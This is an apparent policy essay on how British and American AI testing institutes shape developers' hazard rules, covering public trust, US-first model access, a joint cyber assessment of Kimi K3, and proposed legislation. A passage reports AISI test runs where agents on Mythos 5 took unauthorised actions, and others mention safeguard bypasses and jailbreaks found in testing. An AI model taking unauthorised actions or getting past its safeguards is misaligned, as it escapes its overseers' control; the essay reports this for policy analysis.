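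Americans are more sceptical of their government. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that, of 5,410 adults surveyed, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. If people distrust both about equally, it isn't obvious that a government's approval would make a company's rule more acceptable to them.

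Americans may prefer that someone other than a government institute test AI. In a 2025 survey of about 3,000 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% said that independent experts should conduct AI safety tests. CAISI's scientists are experts, but people who have read about the White House's role might be less likely to consider them independent.

The most useful evidence from outside the two countries is Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries. Pew asked how much people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the typical country, 53% had at least some trust in the European Union, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. People often trusted their own government more. In Indonesia, 74% trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United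 States.

These figures count against the claim that American testers lend legitimacy to a developer's rules worldwide. When a US agency backs a hazard rule that applies to a virologist in Jakarta, the backing comes from a government that people abroad trust less, on average, than the EU. An endorsement from her own government would probably persuade her more, but developers rarely mention having one.

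However, people may trust a government's laboratories even if they don't trust it to regulate AI. Someone who dislikes a president may still believe that the government's weapons scientists know what would help a bomb-maker. The fieldwork for these surveys also predates the disputes of 2026. The withdrawal of Fable 5 affected users around the world and may have changed how foreigners see American control of AI, for better or worse.

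### Does official approval make people accept a rule?

Researchers can measure how much an endorsement increases people's acceptance of rules by running experiments that give randomly chosen groups different information about the same institution and compare their answers. Surveys can't isolate this effect, because people who trust an institution may have accepted its rules anyway.

*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), by the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, reports experiments of this kind with almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read a statement from a government, from civil society groups or from one of five international organisations, praising or criticising that organisation. Dellmuth and Tallberg then measured how legitimate people thought the organisation was.

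Statements from governments and civil society groups had stronger effects than statements from the organisation itself. If the same is true of AI companies, a developer gains more from mentioning a government tester than from praising its own safeguards. The finding also suggests that a non-profit's opinion could influence the public as much as an official one, so METR's reviews might matter for more than their technical content.

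Criticism also had more effect than praise. A favourable report from AISI may therefore help a developer's reputation less than a critical one hurts it, which gives developers another reason to control what testers publish. The same asymmetry could hurt the testers, since one well-publicised story about political interference at CAISI might undo the trust built by many careful evaluations.

People respond to how an institution works as well as to who praises it. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg described institutions with different qualities to people in four countries. Procedures and results both affected how legitimate people found the institutions, and democracy and fairness mattered as well as expertise. An institute that supplies expertise to a developer may make people somewhat more willing to accept the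 developer's rules, but the developer would still lack an appeal process.

Unlike those two studies, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, was about AI. It combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger where the stakes were high. This supports the worry that customers may treat a mention of AISI's tests as a certificate, despite AISI's disclaimers. But the participants were deciding whether to use a system, so the finding may not apply to a biologist deciding whether to accept a model's refusal to answer her question. She might be glad that someone had tested the model and still resent the refusal.

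None of these experiments tested AISI or CAISI, so it is uncertain how much their involvement changes people's acceptance of a hazard rule. In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could describe the same refusal to everyone, but tell some people that the company had decided alone, others that AISI had tested the safeguard, and others that a US agency had helped to write the rule. With about 1,000 people in each group, they could reliably detect a difference of six or seven percentage points. They would need participants in countries such as Indonesia and Kenya as well as in Britain and America. Another group should read that AISI had tested the safeguard but does not certify models as safe. If approval were much lower in that group than among people told only about the testing, much of AISI's effect would have come from people mistaking testing for certification.

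## Whose security priorities do the rules reflect?

A virologist in Jakarta has less reason to resent a rule that British and American agencies helped to shape if her own government would have wanted the same rule. So one could say that a hazard rule reflects one country's priorities to the extent that it would be different if the other affected countries had an equal say in it.

Nobody can run that comparison directly, but four choices provide indirect evidence:

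- which hazards the testers study;
- who gets to test or use a model first;
- whose infrastructure the models help to protect;
- who counts as a threat.

A mostly American list of early users is weak evidence that the rules favor American security priorities, because American companies write much of the world's software and might come first on any sensible list. Better evidence would be a choice explained by nationality rather than danger.

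### From safety to security

When Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute in February 2025, the government announced that it would run a criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes that threaten British citizens, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle promised protection for "our citizens – and those of our allies". Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from" and share its research with allies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

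AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, saw the defence partnership as a move towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute linked the new name to the government's refusal to sign the declaration from that month's AI summit in Paris.

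The American change was blunter. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

The hazards changed much less than the institutes' language. AISI was already publishing tests of models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities in May 2024, under its old name, and CAISI's 2025 mission covers the same three fields. AISI also kept studying subjects that would not be a defence ministry's first priority, such as whether chatbots misinform voters or flatter their users. The developers' rules on biology and cyber security would probably look much the same if neither institute had changed its name.

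The work's intended beneficiaries changed, and this affects hazard rules by changing what the testers examine. Expert testing is scarce. In 2025, AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards, and a company that gets such reports about its biology filter will improve it. A health ministry in a poorer country might have preferred the testers to find out whether the model gives sound medical advice in Swahili. That country loses something when the testers work on other problems, but this doesn't make the biology filter wrong for its people.

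### America first, then Britain

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September (relayed in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had been helping to run CAISI at the commerce secretary's invitation.

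A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The US went first "because they're American companies", the official said, and this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI earlier that month, and Politico reported that the company appeared to be complying with the request. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second model in a month that the company had not submitted to AISI. The request is a simpler explanation than resentment over AISI's disclosure in August that a test of Mythos 5 had gone wrong, but Anthropic declined to comment, and both may have played a part.

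OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September after AISI had tested it. If the policy covered every frontier model, American agencies must have finished with Astra early enough to leave the British time to test it before release. Otherwise, the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

The official's reason is a sensible one for showing governments a model before the public, but it doesn't explain why one government should see it before another. A model that can break into networks will find weaknesses in government systems, and it is better to repair those before more people can use the model. British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, so the argument applies equally to them. Only the companies' nationality explains why one government should go first. The official could have cited AISI's August accident as a security reason for holding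 models back, but did not do so in the published remarks.

If AISI gets a model only after American agencies have had their turn, it may have no time for a useful test. Suppose a developer has a model ready six weeks before launch, and the agencies take the full 30 days that the June executive order allows. AISI then has 12 days. At the pace it described in 2024, it might finish its automated tests but have to skip probing the model by hand, and the developer would have almost no time to fix whatever AISI found.

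On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to questions. By 1 December, AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help.

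These few weeks make it hard to describe the arrangement as a partnership of equals. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable was a sign of British standing. Three months later, a request from one White House office was apparently enough to interrupt that access, and Britain had no law or contract that entitled it to insist. AISI influences how hard a safeguard is to defeat, because developers fix the weaknesses it finds. American officials have much more influence over who sees a model and when, including whether AISI does.

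### Who gets to defend themselves first?

The Commerce Department's June order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also cut off ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency. Some early testers of the older Mythos Preview kept access to that version, including the American companies Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

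Anthropic withdrew the two newer models from everyone, so the order did not single out ENISA. Europeans gain when Cisco finds a flaw in its own equipment, because European hospitals use that equipment too. The return of Mythos 5 is stronger evidence of national priorities. On 26 June the government restored access for a set of US organisations. The model's danger does not explain why a small American company could be trusted with it before ENISA, which advises 27 governments on cyber security. In September, Mythos 5.1 also went to US organisations first.

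European authorities responded by regulating what was within their authority. In May, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the eurozone, told them to repair their technology faster because AI was shortening the time they had. US regulators had set no formal expectations by then, according to Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. In July, the ECB ordered banks to fix the gaps by 31 October. The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026).

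The central bank could set a deadline for repairs, but it could not make Anthropic supply the model best suited to finding the flaws. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, less than two months before the deadline, a bank in Frankfurt could not use it unless the bank was among the chosen US organisations. The bank could still use Fable 5.1, which was allowed to find flaws, so it was at a disadvantage but not defenceless. Regulators in smaller economies are in a weaker position. They can also set deadlines, but their banks usually have less money for repairs, and American developers have less commercial reason to give those banks early access.

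Excluded customers can also look for other suppliers. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, an industry source warned that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The administration was then running a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said the June order showed that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the order could be a one-off. The White House defended the order as part of balancing innovation against national security.

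If Ball is right, the order did harm even by the administration's own standards. A foreign operator who gives up on American models can download a Chinese one, which no American hazard rule covers.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI have tested models together since 2024, when they published joint pre-release evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. The next joint evaluation of a particular model that AISI lists, from July 2026, was of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

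Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run the model, by 27 July. The two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns partial credit for getting part of the way. The second, The Last Ones, is the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview.

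| | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that gave full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and notes that the institutes did not name the models included in it.

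The gap between zero successes and 20 is too large to be chance, so K3 was weaker at building attacks. The network test was less reassuring. K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, which no model had managed before Mythos Preview in April. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up in AISI's April results. So a model whose weights anyone would soon be able to download had reached, roughly three months later, a milestone that had led Anthropic to withhold a model from general release. The institutes did report that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks, but their first finding was that it performed "significantly below" the leading models.

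An ordinary hazard assessment would also need tests of the American models with their safeguards on, but the institutes switched them off. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might get more help from a weaker model that complied than from a stronger one that refused, so the assessment doesn't show which public version would help a criminal more.

The institutes plotted the results over time with one trend line for American models and another for Chinese ones. CAISI had similarly compared an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with American models in mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. The mathematics and software engineering comparisons are more useful for tracking a competitor than for finding a danger. The AI Security Institute examined a similar question on its own that summer, but compared open-weight models with closed ones.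 It found that two leading open models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind, a smaller gap than for most of 2025.

The choice of frame affects who looks like a threat. An American open model deserves the same scrutiny as a Chinese one if the worry is that anyone can strip the safeguards from downloadable weights, but it is good news if the worry is China's progress. CAISI's frame follows from its mission, which requires it to study "adversary" systems. In line with that frame, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicised the K3 result as a sign that the United States still led in AI.

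Publication followed the same pattern. CAISI published the K3 assessment during the pause in its public reports, about three weeks after Senator Budd had asked for them to resume. AISI was publishing the assessment too, which would have made it awkward for CAISI to stay silent. Even so, if competition were setting the priorities, one would expect an exception for a foreign competitor's model.

National priorities affected which model the institutes chose, what they compared it with, and when the public heard about it. This doesn't make the measurements wrong. ExploitBench is public, and researchers in Beijing could run it themselves.

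### What China treats as dangerous

In October 2026, Moonshot made a hazard judgment much like those of its American rivals. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its downloadable models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard depends on how capable other companies' models are, so as long as American models are ahead, each new Moonshot model can be better at hacking than the last and still meet it.

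Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Operators left out of the American access programmes have reason to take this argument seriously.

On 16 October, a week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government published its own proposals in a draft list of export controls. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code or to keep changing it so that defences fail to recognise it. AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) also mentions a ban on exporting models trained on Chinese "core data". The draft would restrict, but not ban, the export of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The stated risk is that someone might use them against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems.

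Chinese and American officials therefore agree that AI-written attacks are dangerous, and they chose similar export controls. Such controls keep a technology from foreigners but leave it available at home, as the US order on Fable 5 was meant to do.

Both governments also mix concerns about danger with commercial interests. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 12 solar technologies among the 40 additions, and solar panels don't raise the same fears as viruses. The revision is routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

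China differs sharply from the United States and Britain over speech. Its 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, and require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Lutnick complained about censorship when he gave CAISI its mission, and the British government said AISI would not focus on freedom of speech. If every country had an equal say in hazard rules, some would ask for political censorship, so the resulting rules would not necessarily suit the virologist in Jakarta better.

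### Can two countries make rules that serve everyone?

The rules can be defended even if they reflect national priorities. An engineered virus would not stop at a border, and a flaw in V8 affects anyone who uses Chrome. If AISI finds a way past a biology filter and the developer closes it, people in Jakarta get the same protection as people in Leeds, without paying for the test. Indonesia would probably support the fix if it had a vote.

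There is good evidence that governments agree on the main biological hazard. More than 180 states, including the United States, China, India and Kenya, have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. On the narrow question of whether an AI model should help someone make a biological weapon, British and American testers are enforcing a judgment that nearly every government has accepted by treaty.

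But members of the same treaty disagree about sharing biological technology. Under Article X, they promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Developing countries have complained for decades that Western export controls on biological equipment break this promise. Western governments reply that the controls help prevent weapons. Both sides accept the ban but disagree about how much peaceful science, and whose, is worth obstructing to prevent weapons.

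AI hazard rules raise the same dispute. As a hypothetical example, suppose a filter blocks 1,000 harmless virology questions a month in the United States and 1,000 in Indonesia, and a trusted access programme that admits only Americans restores 900 of the American answers. Both countries get the same protection from attackers, but Indonesian scientists lose 1,000 answers a month and American scientists lose 100. The Indonesian losses may also matter more for Indonesians' health if many of the blocked questions are about diseases that are common in Indonesia and rare in the United States.

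In cyber security, too, giving American organisations access to a model first mainly benefits Americans unless other countries use the same software. When a company in California repairs a flaw in a web browser, users everywhere receive the update, so it hardly matters which country the company is in. But another country's payment system or old water plant may run on software that nobody else uses. American defenders have no reason to examine that software, and the engineers who run it aren't allowed to use the model. Meanwhile, attackers may get similar abilities from other models as those catch up.

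Each additional user adds a risk of theft or misuse, so defenders of the rules can justify a short list of first users, but that risk doesn't determine who should be on it. A list based on how much harm a failure would cause might include the operator of a payment system that 50 million people rely on, in any country with adequate security, before an American firm whose failure would inconvenience a few thousand.

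The objection that the rules import foreign priorities is therefore weak when applied to refusals to help with weapons or with writing malicious code, since most governments would want those refusals anyway. It is much stronger when applied to decisions about who gets exceptions, who receives defensive tools early, and how much research to sacrifice. Those decisions have so far tended to favour organisations in the United States, and British organisations have not obviously done better than German or Kenyan ones.

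### What can the International Network do?

The institutes include other countries mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Together they have roughly one-seventh of the world's population. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. China and India are not members, although the Network planned to continue its discussions at India's AI summit in February 2026.

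The Network produces advice on how to test. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its contents, including choosing suitable benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full abilities, and keeping proper logs. The document itself, NAAIMES (2026), is addressed to third-party evaluators but doesn't bind them. It also doesn't give the Network's members a right to see unreleased models or a vote on who may use them.

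Advice on testing can still matter. The Canadian institute argued in an accompanying essay that evaluators should share as much as they safely can about their aims and methods, and withhold only dangerous details such as biological datasets or ways to bypass safeguards. If AISI and CAISI followed this advice, a ministry in Nairobi could judge for itself how much to rely on a British or American test result. France's institute advised evaluators who are short of time or money to start by asking what decision a test will inform. That advice is useful to a small institute that can't copy AISI's programme.

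The United States openly promotes its own values and interests in the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI aims to promote technical practices there that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI also promised to keep advocating for US interests. Other governments presumably promote their own interests too, but a shared method for measuring whether a model can break into a computer network shouldn't need to reflect any country's values.

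The history of the Network's name gives some idea of how much influence the other members have. In the summer of 2025, after London and Washington had dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names, the members discussed renaming the Network too. Some objected and the proposal failed, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. At a meeting in December, the Network dropped "safety" anyway. The UK became its coordinator at the same meeting, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. The objectors had only delayed the change by about five months, even though the larger members would have lost nothing by keeping the name.

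Britain has also made separate arrangements with Australia, whose institute AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with, and with Germany, which issued a joint statement with the UK in June on working together on AI safety and security. Such agreements could spread AISI's knowledge to more governments, but they can't guarantee those governments early access to American models, because AISI's own access depends on American companies and, as events in September showed, on the White House.

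## Which reforms would make the decisions public and accountable?

When Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in September, AISI had no legal right to object, though Parliament could give it one. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed going further by letting the government block a release. Either change would give the state's role in hazard rules a clearer legal basis. But the sponsors mostly want to stop companies from being too lax, so their proposals would help less when a filter blocks a biologist's harmless question or a foreign hospital can't get a restricted model.

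### Should AISI have a right to test?

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Two years later, testing by AISI was still voluntary. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended that system in evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He pointed out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving AISI their recent core models before release. That argument weakened in September, when a single White House request apparently interrupted that access.

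Narayan sounded tougher in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that he was about to warn in a speech that AI developers could not be left to regulate themselves. But his planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of critical infrastructure, such as water companies, report AI-related security breaches. They would put no duty on the developer whose model the attacker used. Butcher mentions no plan for compulsory testing, so the government's position seems to be the one Narayan gave in July.

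A statute would have to define what AISI could demand. As eWeek notes, the statute could cover only the model, or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. AISI's accident in July shows why the scope matters. AISI gave agents internet access in 122 test runs and recorded 19 unauthorised actions across ten of them, 17 by agents running on Mythos 5. Testing the same model without internet access could not have revealed these actions. The statute would also have to guarantee enough time for testing, since a right to test a model two days before launch would be of little use.

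Such a law might mainly benefit AISI's independence, because a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model from AISI. The company would still decide whether to release the model, unless Parliament also gave someone the power to block a release. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so a developer might just launch there later.

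### Three bills in Congress

On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Its letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), also called for mandatory, independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December.

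| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Latest step | Summary of revised bill, 19 November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
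| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained. States may well use this freedom, since a report commissioned by California's governor has already proposed emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

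None of the bills is close to becoming law. When Trahan released her summary, she said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the full text would follow. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have more power in the next Congress, but a bill will still need the signature of a president who, Butcher reports, thinks American developers should largely police themselves.

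If one of them did pass, it would be much clearer who authorised a decision. In June, Commerce had to use export controls to withdraw Fable 5. A law written for AI models could set out when officials may intervene and what they must prove. A formal order under such a law would also be much easier to challenge in court than a phone call. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises both "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

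The SAFE AI Act's timing is a problem because the commerce secretary could stop a release before the standards meant to guide such decisions were in force. The secretary's emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors describe the emergency power as "targeted" at serious and immediate danger, so it matters a lot how narrowly the final text defines that danger.

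A regulator also needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass a test before release is effective only to the extent that CAISI can run the tests, and CAISI's budget is small. It also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress funds it.

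The bills would do less to make the hazard rules themselves public. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closest. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A biologist could have read what the model she used was supposed to refuse. But companies could have redacted information about "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might well include the rules a classifier follows and how many harmless questions it blocks.

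Hashim and colleagues describe many duties to prevent harm but no right for a user whom a safeguard wrongly blocks. The SAFE AI Act could make wrongful blocks more common, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A company that is liable for the damage its model does, but not for the useful work it refuses, has a reason to choose stricter safeguards.

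People abroad would gain little. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covered AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that Congress would regulate services sold to Kenyans and Indonesians. A democratic legislature would then set the rules for those services, but Kenyans and Indonesians can't vote for its members.

### How high should the bar for blocking a model be?

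Anthropic has been offering Congress its own draft bill, which would set a much higher bar for intervention, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

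Under that standard, Commerce would have had to argue about the danger to justify withdrawing Fable 5. If Anthropic's account is right, Commerce would have struggled, because weaker models could already do what the jailbreak allowed. It would have had a better chance if officials had evidence that the jailbreak unlocked most of Mythos 5's abilities.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He has a point about the word "imminent". A model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic over several years might never pose an imminent risk, yet it could do far more than $1 billion of damage. A better threshold would combine the size and probability of the harm, and would also consider whether blocking the model would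 prevent it.

### The voluntary alternative

Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Butcher article describes the accord as self-regulation. On 3 December, the White House said six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

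*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the deadline was set by the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The Accord's main advantage is speed, because if the companies keep their word, all six will have auditors before Congress has voted on anything.

However, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start. Until then, an auditor may have little to check a company against except the company's own rules. Such an audit could catch a lapse like the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, but it would not assess whether the classifier should block so much virology.

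The developers also hire the auditors. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits, and regulators can punish auditors who do them badly. Under a voluntary accord, a developer can drop a strict auditor or leave the accord, and may lose only the government's goodwill. That goodwill has mattered a good deal over the past year, so developers will probably comply. Their compliance would then depend on the same informal pressure that made officials so hard to hold to account in the spring and summer.

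### Separating the benchmark from the assessor

The June executive order directed the head of the NSA to set the secret benchmark for cyber abilities and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that experts outside the government cannot catch the agency's mistakes. If the benchmark contains a faulty task, a harmless model might cross the threshold or a dangerous one might fall below it, and the people who wrote the test would also review the result.

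The federation proposes bringing in research centres that outside organisations run under long-term contracts with the federal government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with the relevant agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The centres would check the evaluations, and agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision.

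This would make the benchmark more reliable without publishing it. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. They would be independent of AI companies, but less so of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Another department or Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office could choose them instead.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, the federal cyber security agency, and base the criteria on what an organisation does. This half of the proposal is more useful to people outside government, because it would let them see why one company got a model and another did not.

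Adding an assessor takes time and money. The federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts and secure buildings. That seems right for a few models a year, but Google alone released four in seven weeks this autumn. If each one needed a separate assessment, the centres would need more people or a quick way to clear small updates.

### What can the European Union's regulator do?

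The European Union already has the kind of regulator that the American bills would create. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but they don't need the Commission's approval to release them.

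The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must meet the Act's requirements another way. The code requires outside evaluators to test for risks that include biological weapons and cyber-attacks. It makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer reports the results to the AI Office, so a regulator can ask why it chose a particular evaluator or skipped a test.

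The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

The EU still leaves the first hazard judgment to the company, which writes its own safety framework and decides how much risk to accept, subject to the Commission's review. American states have moved in a similar direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

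The Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2026, so it is too early to know how well it will use its powers, but the law has clear gaps. A business that builds products on a model can complain to the AI Office, but only by alleging that the developer broke the Act, and refusing too many harmless biology questions is not in itself a breach. The Act also covers models that a company offers in Europe but can't force a company to offer one, so it didn't help ENISA when the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

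### Shared standards

Developers asked for shared international standards at the United Nations in September 2026, and the United States refused. The companies had a commercial reason to ask, because complying with one set of rules is cheaper than complying with twenty. But the request also partly answered the complaint that two countries' agencies shape rules for everyone. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up the idea in his own UN speech, pledging that the UK would pursue common safety standards when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027, according to Butcher.

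The G20 includes China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, none of which belongs to the testers' International Network, so an agreement there would represent many more of the people whom hazard rules affect. It would probably have to be narrow, covering refusals to help with biological weapons but not who gets the best hacking tools first. Without the United States, where most of the leading developers are, even a good agreement would depend on those developers to adopt it voluntarily.

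### Objections to licensing

Licensing may entrench large firms. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but two-thirds for a start-up that takes in $30 million. Congress can limit this effect by exempting smaller developers, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied independent verification only to "very large" ones. The informal arrangement also favours large firms, because the White House showed its testing framework to the companies it had invited.

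Requiring approval may also slow down defence. If approval takes 60 days, hospitals and banks wait 60 days longer for a tool that could find their security flaws. Officials could reduce this harm by letting carefully chosen defenders use the model during the review. That works only if officials choose them quickly and fairly, which is another reason to publish the criteria.

I find the risk of political abuse harder to answer.

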